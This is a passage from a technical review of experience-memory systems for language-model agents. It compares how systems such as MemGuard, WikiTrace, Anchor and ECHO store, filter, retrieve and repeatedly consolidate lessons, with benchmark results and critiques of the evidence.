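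The promised token savings had not appeared by the end of the AIME 2024 test. Claude used an average of 1,831 tokens per question with the cumulative cheatsheet and 494 with an empty one. However, the test had only 30 questions, which left little opportunity for later savings to offset the extra tokens.

Zhang and colleagues call ACE "self-improving" and argue that playbooks get better by accumulating detail. Their only plot over time shows the collapse of Dynamic Cheatsheet, but two other experiments varied how much experience ACE had. Allowing up to five passes through the training tasks instead of one raised the average AppWorld score from 56.8% to 59.4%. Starting the test with a playbook from the training tasks raised it from 56.1% to 59.5%. However, the first experiment reused the same tasks and the second compared only two starting points, so neither shows whether early entries helped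 to improve later ones.

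## Deciding which episodes and lessons deserve to be stored

A deployed agent can write a lesson after every task, but it often doesn't know whether it did the task correctly. A customer may leave without reporting a wrong refund, and a program may run without errors but give wrong results. The agent or a second model therefore has to judge each episode, and a wrong judgment can keep a good example out of the store or let a bad one in.

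### How failures enter the store as successes

Let p be the agent's success rate, r the share of successes that the judge recognizes, and a the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The share of stored "successes" that are really failures is then

(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + pr]

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared about 52,000 verdicts by its judge models with benchmark results that the judges never saw. The judges accepted 9.3% of failures. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, was 88.1%, which implies they recognized about 85.5% of successes. The table applies these rates to 1,000 episodes by agents of different ability.

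| Agent's success rate | Successes stored | Failures stored as successes | Failures as a share of the store |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 684 | 19 | 3% |
| 50% | 428 | 47 | 10% |
| 20% | 171 | 74 | 30% |
| 5% | 43 | 88 | 67% |

The same judge can leave a strong agent with a fairly clean store and a weak agent with one filled mostly with failures, so weak agents get the least reliable material even though they have the most to learn. Gains could compound, because an agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 50% also gets cleaner lessons. Declines could compound in the same way.

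A less accurate judge stores more failures as successes. ReasoningBank's agent judges its own attempts with 72.7% accuracy. If a judge with that accuracy mislabeled successes and failures at the same rate, 27% of the stored successes would be failures, even for an agent that solved half its tasks.

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from an episode that was judged correctly. Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of an agent that filters a table on a website and edits the first row. If that happens to be the right row, the episode succeeds, but the lesson "edit the first row" will fail when a later table is sorted differently.

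### Keeping the judge's verdict with each memory

MemGuard, the system that Wang, Dong and colleagues propose, works without right answers. After each task it does the following:

1. A judge model reads the request, the trajectory, the result and any feedback the agent received, such as an error message. It gives four scores from 1 to 5, for whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson could apply elsewhere.
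2. The system converts these scores into a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the reward is in a middle range or the scores disagree, the judge may read the trajectory twice more, once for supporting evidence and once for risks.
4. A model writes up to three memories. They become active only if the reward is at least 0.70 and the system's confidence in the verdict is at least 0.60. The system rejects the others, holds them back provisionally or turns them into warnings.
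5. The reward, confidence and verdict stay attached to each memory. The system uses them later to rank memories, resolve conflicts and decide what to archive.

For a single reading, the reward is

R = ¼ Σ (v(j) − 1)/4

where v(j) is the score on criterion j, averaged over the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible score. In one example, an agent edited the first row of a filtered table without checking that it was the right one. The website confirmed the edit, but the judge gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, so R is about 0.44. The system therefore stored a provisional warning to check a row's identity before editing it.

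The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-Plus, one of four models tested. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks. The "one-time filter" uses the judge to decide what to store, then discards the judge's scores. The version without admission checks comes closest to storing everything, although it still merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.

| Benchmark | No memory (%) | One-time filter (%) | MemGuard without admission checks (%) | Full MemGuard (%) |
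|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks | 60.8 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks | 76.6 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 83.6 |
| WebArena, tasks | 44.2 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| Mind2Web, steps | 42.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 51.8 |

MemGuard's results show that choosing what to store matters, but no more than maintaining it afterwards. Without admission checks, the system keeps 55% to 61% of its gain over having no memory. Removing the checks lowers its score by 2.7 to 5.6 points, while removing the later maintenance lowers it by 3.7 to 6.4 points.

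The later steps also catch some of the judge's mistakes. Wang, Dong and colleagues reviewed 800 verdicts by hand and found 60 wrongly accepted episodes. MemGuard kept 38 of them out of active memory. The agent later retrieved 18 of the remaining 22 and acted on 12 of those. Six task failures were linked to these bad memories.

When 30% of the verdicts were randomly corrupted to simulate a less reliable judge, Qwen-3.5-Plus with the one-time filter scored slightly below the agent without memory on every benchmark except Mind2Web. MemGuard still scored above the no-memory agent on all four benchmarks, with 52.1% on WebArena. Replacing the Qwen judge with a Gemini model lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, so the gains don't depend on the judge and agent being related models.

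Judging, writing and upkeep used 4,000 to 5,800 extra tokens per task, but the agent took fewer steps, so the total was only 1,000 to 2,500 tokens higher than without memory. The token comparison with ReasoningBank is incomplete because it leaves out the tokens ReasoningBank uses for judging and writing.

### MemGuard's success along the stream

Wang, Dong and colleagues also plotted cumulative success after each fifth of the task stream. The methods perform similarly at first, then ReasoningBank gradually moves ahead of the agent without memory, and MemGuard moves further ahead. The differences are clearest on WebArena and Mind2Web.

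Such a gap can widen after learning has stopped. If a store adds nothing in the first fifth of the stream and six points in each later fifth, the cumulative average gain rises from 0 to 3, 4, 4.5 and finally 4.8 points.

In a longer test, Qwen-3.5-Plus worked through all 2,294 repairs in the full version of SWE-bench in chronological order, carrying its store throughout. The table shows MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank in each fifth of the test, averaged over two runs.

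| Part of the stream completed | Lead over all tasks so far (points) | Lead in the latest fifth (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 4.04 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 4.25 |
| 100% | 2.96 | 5.88 |

MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank grew, but this doesn't establish that its gains compound. The test had no agent without memory, so the lead may have grown because MemGuard improved or because ReasoningBank got worse as its store filled up. Most of the growth also came in one jump between the second and third fifths of the test. The final lead of 5.88 points amounts to about 27 of the last 459 repairs.

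### Keeping every lesson together with its evidence

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and let the agent check a lesson before using it. They studied 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language-model judge linked 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item itself was wrong.

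ExpeL produced the incorrect rule that an ALFWorld task that involves examining an object under a lamp is finished once the object is next to the lit lamp. The trajectory behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent received only the rule.

WikiTrace stores three linked layers. The top layer holds up to three insights per episode, each with a description of when it applies. Each insight links to a summary of why the episode succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The system never edits or deletes an insight, so stored insights can contradict each other.

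On a new task, the agent reads all the insights. It is instructed to open the linked files if an insight lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed episode, or if an action fails. In a Minecraft crafting task, for example, one insight wrongly ruled out a procedure that another recommended. The agent opened the successful trajectory, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. An agent with the same insights but no links followed the wrong one and failed.

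Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight benchmarks, using memories from 38 to 54 earlier episodes for each. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with all the insights and 90.2 when the links were added. The links helped most on the two crafting benchmarks, where results varied widely between runs. On the other six, they added an average of 2.1 points.

The links also reduced the harm from memory. Among tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with insights alone, 4.5% with links, and 9.7% when run again without memory.

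In the text-based simulations, the agent with links did better than the agent with insights alone even in episodes where it never opened a linked file, so reading the evidence can't explain the whole improvement. The instructions may have made the agent more selective, since it also reported using fewer insights in those episodes.

WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the insights alone. That cost will rise as the store grows, because the agent reads every insight at the start. The builder also had a record of whether each episode had succeeded, which a deployed agent often would not have.

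### Testing a lesson on the decision that produced it

Anchor, which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, tests whether a lesson changes the agent's behaviour before storing it:

1. After an episode, a model reads the trajectory and the feedback. It picks up to five important decisions, labels each as one to repeat or one to correct, and writes a hint for it.
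2. The system recreates the situation just before the decision and measures the probability of each available action, with and without the hint. It doesn't carry out any action.
3. The hint must change these probabilities by a minimum amount.
4. The change must also be in the right direction. For a good decision, the hint must make the original action the most likely one and raise its probability by at least 4 points. For a bad decision, it must lower the original action's probability by at least 10 points or make another action the most likely.

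The system measures the size of the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

M = H((P + P′)/2) − [H(P) + H(P′)]/2

where P and P′ are the probabilities without and with the hint, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. M is 0 if the hint changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. The minimum is 0.05 for a good decision and 0.12 for a bad one.

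Suppose an agent at a sink can either clean a plate or walk away. A hint that raises the probability of cleaning from 50% to 80% gives M = 0.07, enough to reinforce a good decision. A hint that cuts the probability of wrongly walking away from 70% to 30% gives M = 0.119, and the system narrowly rejects the hint.

Yin and colleagues built a store from 200 ALFWorld tasks and tested Qwen3.5-27B on 402 others:

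| What the agent stored | Solved (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 61.2 |
| Every hint | 73.4 |
| Hints that passed the size test | 74.9 |
| Hints that passed both tests, from good decisions only | 86.8 |
| Hints that passed both tests, from bad decisions only | 83.8 |
| All hints that passed both tests | 96.3 |

Most of the improvement over storing every hint came from testing whether each hint moved the agent towards or away from a mistake, since even a hint with a strong effect can make the agent do worse. The full system also stored 41% fewer hints than the version that kept them all.

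SimpleMem, which compresses memories instead of replaying decisions, also did well with the same model, reaching 92.5%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, it solved only 32.8% of tasks, compared with Anchor's 87.1%.

On ALFWorld, the test compares only the first token of each action, so it can't distinguish taking an apple from taking a mug and will reject a hint that only corrects the choice of object. Anchor also needs a list of possible actions and access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer. Like WikiTrace, it used feedback from the benchmark to build its store.

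Testing five hints means replaying a decision ten times, but this happens only while the agent is building its store. On WebShop, Anchor used about 86.9 million tokens to build the store and solve 4,055 test tasks. This was about 34% fewer than ReasoningBank used, perhaps partly because Anchor's agent took fewer steps per task.

### What failed episodes can teach

Lessons from failures added to the gains in all three systems, but by very different amounts. Removing warnings from MemGuard lowered Qwen-3.5-Plus's performance by 1.1 to 1.9 points, while adding hints from bad decisions to Anchor's store raised its success rate by 9.5 points. On the crafting and science tasks, Lee and colleagues got better results using only insights from failed episodes than using only those from successful ones, and the best results using both.

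Insights from failures also carried more risk. When given only these insights, the agent failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks that it usually solved without memory. Adding access to the original trajectories reduced this to 7.1%.

A failed attempt at one goal can also show how to reach another. Hindsight experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, treats an episode that missed its goal as a successful example of reaching wherever it ended up. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for language-model agents. In its method, ECHO, a model can also remove wasted steps and write out routes to goals that the agent could have reached but didn't.

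In one episode, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed within sight of a grey star. Reflexion produced general advice about moving carefully, and Agent Workflow Memory stored nothing because the attempt had failed. ECHO stored a three-step route to the star. It makes one model call to summarize the trajectory, one to list possible goals and one to write a route to each. If the store already has a route to the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one. It could therefore keep a wrong route over a longer, correct one, although Hu and colleagues found this very rare.

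They tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten simulated buildings, each with four rooms and four objects. In each building, the agent received 16 requests to pick up an object, always starting from the same place. Its average reward was 80% higher with ECHO than without memory, and 42% higher than with the next best method. When they gave the agent 40 of the rewritten routes, it reached the goal on 34 of them. Only two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the route. In the other four, the agent didn't follow its instructions.

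These conditions suit ECHO, because a route to one of only four objects is likely to be useful again soon. ECHO's results were weaker when an agent had to answer 248 questions by contacting simulated colleagues. Agents with ECHO or Agent Workflow Memory each used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than an agent with no memory, but Reflexion gave the most accurate answers.

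## Retrieving stored lessons and acting on them

A stored lesson can improve a new attempt only if the agent receives it and acts on it. Either step can fail. ECHO's agent, for example, sometimes had a workable route but didn't follow it.

### Searching for similar tasks

Most systems search the store by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each task description. When a new task arrives, the system ranks the past tasks by cosine similarity,

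sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. With lists of only two numbers, (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) have a similarity of 0.

This ranking reflects how alike two tasks sound, not whether the earlier attempt went well. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, give an invented ALFWorld example in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table:

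| Past task | Similarity | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| Heat a tomato and put it on the dining table | 0.92 | Failed: the agent tried to heat the tomato without picking it up |
| Heat a potato and put it on the dining table | 0.88 | Failed: the agent put the potato on the table before heating it |
| Heat a mug and put it on the countertop | 0.86 | Failed: the agent searched cabinets and drawers for the microwave and ran out of steps |
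| Heat an apple and put it on the dining table | 0.82 | Succeeded |
| Heat a piece of bread and put it on the dining table | 0.75 | Succeeded |

The three closest episodes are all failures, so if the system retrieves only the closest one, the agent gets a procedure that doesn't work. These episodes could still serve as warnings, but only if the agent knows they failed.

Similarity was also a poor predictor of whether guidelines would help on AppWorld. Jayaram and colleagues found that the average similarity between a task and its retrieved guidelines was 0.463 for tasks where the guidelines improved the agent's performance and 0.468 for tasks where they worsened it.

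### Altering stored experience to see whether it matters

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use the experience they receive. They altered the stored text and measured how much the agent's performance changed. They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing that experience greatly changes the agent's behaviour.

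The experiments covered ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a memory system for teams of agents, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. Trajectories and condensed lessons received different alterations:

| Alteration | Trajectories | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading and delete the content | Keep the heading and delete the content |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
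| Irrelevant | Substitute a trajectory from an unrelated task | Substitute general remarks, for example about art and creativity |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error messages |
| Filler | Not used | Replace all the text with symbols such as asterisks |

ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give the agent both trajectories and lessons. With GPT-4o, emptying or replacing the trajectories sharply reduced performance on most tasks, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern with ExpeL. Its HotpotQA score was 53% with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

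The contrast was especially large for G-Memory on ALFWorld. With Qwen3-235B, success fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when irrelevant trajectories replaced human-selected ones, but only to 77.6% when symbols replaced the lessons. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in trajectories the agents collected themselves reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

Trajectories might draw attention away from lessons when an agent receives both. ReasoningBank can help test this explanation because it stores notes without trajectories. Removing the notes lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four WebArena sites tested, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes raised success slightly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit comes from the presence or format of the notes rather than their meaning.

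However, the alterations were not equally severe. A shuffled trajectory shows the agent actions in the wrong order, while a remark about art gives it nothing harmful to follow. The corrupted lessons also remained mostly readable. Part of the gap could therefore be due to differences in how misleading the alterations were, although emptying the trajectories also did substantial damage. A stable success rate can also hide changes in behaviour if newly solved tasks offset new failures.

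Larger models did not close the gap. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL with six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights, and all of them depended more on trajectories than on lessons. They attribute this partly to vague lessons and partly to the way models process long prompts. They estimated the influence of each part of the prompt using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The lessons had little influence, and the agent's current trajectory dominated the later layers of the model. But the estimated influence of the lessons section rose when they emptied it, so these estimates are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

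The effect of altering the memory also depends on the task. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly with ExpeL's normal memory and between 63% and 65% after each alteration to the trajectories or lessons. The model could probably have answered most of these questions without the memory.

### When a lesson changes what the agent does

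Agents do sometimes follow condensed lessons, including bad ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without notes but failed with them. In one case, a shopper wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the search term, apparently without submitting it, and saw unrelated products. Following a note about incomplete search results, it told the shopper it had found no Anker chargers. Without notes, the agent pressed Enter and found several.

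Another of their cases, in which a customer asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022, is less convincing. With notes, the agent followed advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and the evaluator rejected its answer. Without notes, it opened an order and reported $365.42, which the evaluator accepted. But another example in the same appendix dates that order to May 2023, so the accepted answer appears to be wrong.

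Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran a more controlled test on 30 AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect rule for each purpose. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next, solved 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The content of the rules seems to matter here, although the 17-point gain from correct rules is only five tasks. These rules described specific procedures, so they may have been easier to act on than the vague advice in some other systems.

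Jayaram and colleagues also found that the wording of a single guideline could affect the result. Several episodes had led to the same advice, which was to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and failed a task it had solved without memory.

The researchers changed the guideline to have the agent set the limit itself and continue until it got an empty page. The agent then solved the task, and its success rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about four tasks, which is within the range they treat as noise. The mistake also shows why agreement among episodes is weak evidence for a lesson, since they can all lead to the same faulty rule.

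### Copying a retrieved episode

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrieve whole past episodes. One agent writes programs to answer questions about patient records, another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and a third identifies attacks in network traffic. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, a tendency the researchers call experience following. For the patient-record agent, they used code-plagiarism detection software to compare programs. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

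Xiong and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which the driving agent retrieved the same past situations but with correct paths in place of its stored ones. Its success rate changed immediately, so the stored paths must have affected its decisions. When the agent kept every new episode, the gap between its normal performance and its performance with correct paths grew over time. An agent that copies a bad path and stores the result has another bad example to retrieve later.

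The driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with its original 180 examples. Success fell to 32.5% when it also stored every new episode, and rose to 50.9% when it stored only paths close to the correct one. Whether copying helps or harms the agent therefore depends on what the store contains.

Some correct episodes are also poor examples for tasks that look similar. Xiong and colleagues therefore tracked the results of tasks that used each episode, and deleted an episode if its average result was poor after at least five retrievals. When they scored results against correct answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model did the scoring, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A record of past usefulness can thus correct some of the errors of similarity search, but only if the scoring is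 reliable.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The results on copying and faithfulness are mostly compatible. Xiong and colleagues tested whole episodes, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found that agents depend on whole episodes. Agents in the faithfulness experiments responded weakly to condensed lessons, which Xiong and colleagues did not test.

The evidence of copying therefore doesn't show that an agent will follow a short tip just as closely. Fang and colleagues rely on this evidence to argue that IBM's system needs precise retrieval of tips. They may be right, but they need evidence of how closely agents follow tips.

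The findings on trajectories conflict somewhat, since altering them made little difference in question answering. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The patient-record agent answered only 16.9% of questions correctly with its original examples, so it had much more to learn from further episodes than a model that could already answer most of its questions.

### Trajectories, lessons, or guidance written for the task

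Storing only trajectories might be the better design if agents follow trajectories more closely. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared the storage options using three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent built its store from training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks.

| What the agent used | Average success over nine settings (%) |
|---|---:|
| No memory | 40.6 |
| Stored lessons | 49.0 |
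| Stored trajectories and lessons | 49.3 |
| Stored trajectories | 53.5 |
| Temporary guidance written from stored trajectories | 59.9 |

The last method, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories with their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the system either gives the retrieved trajectories to the agent directly or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, a general plan or mistakes to avoid. The system favours the option that worked best on similar past tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. After the task, it discards the guidance.

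Keeping the guidance for later tasks, instead of discarding it, lowered success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. A lesson written for one task may omit a condition that matters in the next, while the original trajectory lets the model reconsider what applies. The default settings were the best of those tried on the same test tasks, so the method's lead may be somewhat exaggerated.

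The timing of the advice may also matter. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave agents stored experience once at the start, at every step, or only when the agent asked for it. An agent asked by writing a special marker in its reasoning, and the system then searched the store using the current situation. Providing experience only on request gave the best results in nearly all settings, across four memory systems and seven models.

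Agents asked for stored experience more often on difficult tasks and at uncertain moments. Withholding it at those points reduced performance, while providing it at random points did not give similar gains. This suggests that agents can often recognize when they need help. However, withholding the experience doesn't test whether agents depend on its exact content.

### How much experience to give the agent

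Retrieving more episodes gives the agent more chances to find a useful one, but also more irrelevant text. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested limits of one, five and ten retrieved trajectories with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Success rates were 86.0%, 96.0% and 91.3% respectively on ALFWorld, and 46.0%, 54.0% and 48.7% on WebShop. Five worked best on both, whereas ReasoningBank did best with notes from a single past task, so the best number depends on the system.

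Jayaram and colleagues varied the number of guidelines on AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks. They used the benchmark's reference agent, and each model wrote its own guidelines.

| Model | Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8 | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12, from a condensed checklist | 82.7 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9 | Not reported |
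| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47, each based on at least two lessons | 85.7 | About 188,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3 | 263,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9 | 110,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24, each based on at least three lessons | 53.6 | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, including some retrieved for the task | 55.4 | 116,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2 | 166,000 |

DeepSeek improved each time it was given more of the guidelines. Each gain is small enough to be noise, but with the full set it solved 16 more tasks than with no memory. The agent rereads the guidelines at each of its roughly 19 steps, so the full set added about 6,000 tokens to the prompt each time.

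The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a selected subset of the guidelines, solving about seven more tasks than with the full set and using 30% fewer tokens. The evidence for this difference is limited because the subset's 55.4% success rate is an average of two runs, the full set had only one run, and the researchers compared the options on the test tasks. The weaker model may also have written worse guidelines, so the experiment doesn't separate its ability to use advice from the quality of the advice. Even the full set raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.3 points, more than the 9.5 points that DeepSeek gained.

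With the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, selecting guidelines also took far fewer tokens than using ACE's playbook. ACE solved 54.8% of tasks, about the same as the selected guidelines, but used 777,000 tokens per task.

### Lessons that came up only once

DeepSeek's condensed checklist of 12 rules produced less than a third of the gain from all 191 guidelines. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that much of the value lies in one-off lessons about particular situations, which a summary tends to omit. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson.

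The results support a more modest version of this claim. The one-off lessons were useful together, but on average each contributed much less than a repeated one. The 47 guidelines based on repeated lessons accounted for 5.9 of the 9.5 points gained and used 27% more tokens than running without memory. Adding the 144 one-off guidelines gained the other 3.6 points, about six tasks, and raised token use to 78% above the no-memory level.

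The less common lessons appeared to matter more in a separate test with CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant. Using GLM-5.3-Flash, CUGA solved 87.8% of the AppWorld tasks without memory, 88.4% with the 29 guidelines based on at least three lessons, and 93.2% with all 164 guidelines. Each figure is the average of two runs. CUGA used 7% more tokens with the 29 guidelines than without memory, and 36% more with all 164.

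With GPT-4.1, CUGA improved only from 71.0% to 72.4%, which could be chance. An earlier test on 50 tasks also found no significant effect, but the researchers later discovered that a bug had prevented the agent from saving new memories.

Guidelines helped most on tasks that a model could almost do. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 81.2% to 97.9% on medium-difficulty tasks and from 66.7% to 77.8% on hard ones. With selected guidelines, gpt-oss-120b completed two of the 21 hard scenarios, up from one. Because an overloaded model may do worse without producing an error message, Jayaram and colleagues now supply a small core of repeated guidelines by default and retrieve the rest as needed.

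## What repeated rewriting does to stored lessons

Condensing the guidelines into IBM's checklist of 12 rules removed most of their benefit in a single round. A deployed agent may condense its stored lessons many times, because new episodes keep arriving while the space in its prompt stays limited. In this process, called consolidation, a model rewrites stored experience into fewer, more general entries, and each round starts from the previous round's text.

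In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated consolidation affects stored lessons. In their main experiments, the lessons came from successful episodes or correct solutions, so flawed source experience could not explain poor results. The lessons usually helped at first but became less useful with further updates, sometimes until the agent did worse than it did without memory.

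### One pass or a stream of updates

The experiments compare two ways of consolidating the same episodes. In one-pass consolidation, a model reads all n trajectories together and writes a single set of lessons:

S = C(τ(1), …, τ(n))

In streamed consolidation, the model reads a small batch of trajectories, B(k), together with the lessons it has already written, and produces a revised set:

S(k) = C(S(k−1), B(k))

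A deployed agent has to update its stored lessons as episodes arrive, since it can't wait for all its future episodes before learning from the early ones. But a detail that the model drops in one update is missing from every later version, unless a new episode supplies it again. If each update keeps a given detail 98% of the time, the chance that the detail survives 100 updates is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

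On ALFWorld, agents with streamed lessons scored 17 to 38 points below agents with one-pass lessons from the same episodes. Lessons were also better when the model consolidated each type of household chore separately, and streamed lessons deteriorated faster when a single batch contained several types.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also built a more controlled test, ARC-AGI Stream. A program generates coloured-grid puzzles by combining one of six rules for selecting objects with one of seven changes to them. For example, a puzzle might require recolouring the largest object or drawing a border around every object inside a frame. The agent sees examples and writes a Python function that makes the same change. Because the program records the rule behind each puzzle, the researchers can check whether a stored lesson mixes up different types of puzzle.

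### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 of these puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them one at a time, saw the correct program for each, and updated its lessons. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles (52.6%) with the lessons in its prompt. With lessons from a single pass over the same puzzles, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, but solving 10 of 19 puzzles is a failure rate of 47%.

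The difference was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 55.8% with streamed lessons and 70.0% when the model consolidated the puzzles in a batch, so batch consolidation now also appeared to reduce accuracy from the 100% starting point. That starting point probably overstates how well the agent does without memory, because the researchers chose puzzles it had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. The repeated runs tested only the two kinds of consolidation, so they don't show how often GPT-5.4 would solve the same 19 puzzles again without memory.

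A wider test does include that comparison. It uses 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory.

| Lessons in the prompt | Average success per run (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58.5 | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1 | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 of 33 |

The figure of 33 out of 33 follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles, but chance can't explain the losses. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle would fail it ten times in a row about once in a thousand.

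Average success changed little after one round because two large effects mostly offset each other. The agent never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 in about 83% of runs, well above its average without memory. The lessons seem to have made the agent more reliable on some types of puzzle while preventing it from solving others. Over the next nine rounds, the benefit shrank but most of the harm remained.

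### The same rise and fall on other tasks

Performance also rose and then fell on tasks closer to an agent's ordinary work. On ScienceWorld, where the model updated its lessons after every four episodes, the score peaked around the 20th update and declined through the 100th, sometimes below the score without memory. On WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.64 when Agent Workflow Memory drew its workflows from 8 examples, but 0.20 when it drew them from 128, the same as without memory.

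One faulty workflow contributed to the WebShop decline by encouraging the agent to keep clicking through pages of search results instead of buying a product. WebShop gives no credit to an agent that never buys anything, and the pass rate rose when the researchers removed the workflow. Part of the decline therefore came from adding a bad entry to the store rather than from gradually losing good advice.

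Good advice disappeared during repeated rewriting in an experiment on ALFWorld. GPT-5.4 wrote ten general lessons from 768 successful episodes, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then updated them 200 times, reading six more episodes each time. With the original lessons, the agent Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 test tasks. After the updates it solved 22, compared with 19 without memory. Two smaller Qwen models each solved 35 tasks after 20 updates. After 200 updates they solved 15 and 16, and without memory each solved 15. GPT-5-nano is a weaker writer than GPT-5.4, which may explain part of the decline.

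The loss can also be sudden. In a similar run, a single update merged 50 lessons into one and cut the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960. Qwen3.5-27B solved 37 tasks before that update and 24 after it. ACE's small edits were meant to prevent this kind of collapse.

Newer models also had this problem when they managed their own memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran four of them in OpenCode, a coding agent, let them freely inspect, revise and delete their stored text, and measured their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

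| Model | No memory (%) | Best score (%) | Updates before the best score | After 400 updates (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both 10 points below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 was back to its starting score, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead. Measuring the declines from each model's best score somewhat exaggerates them, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. GPT-5.5 had initially improved by only one puzzle, but GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles from their peaks, which is harder to explain by luck.

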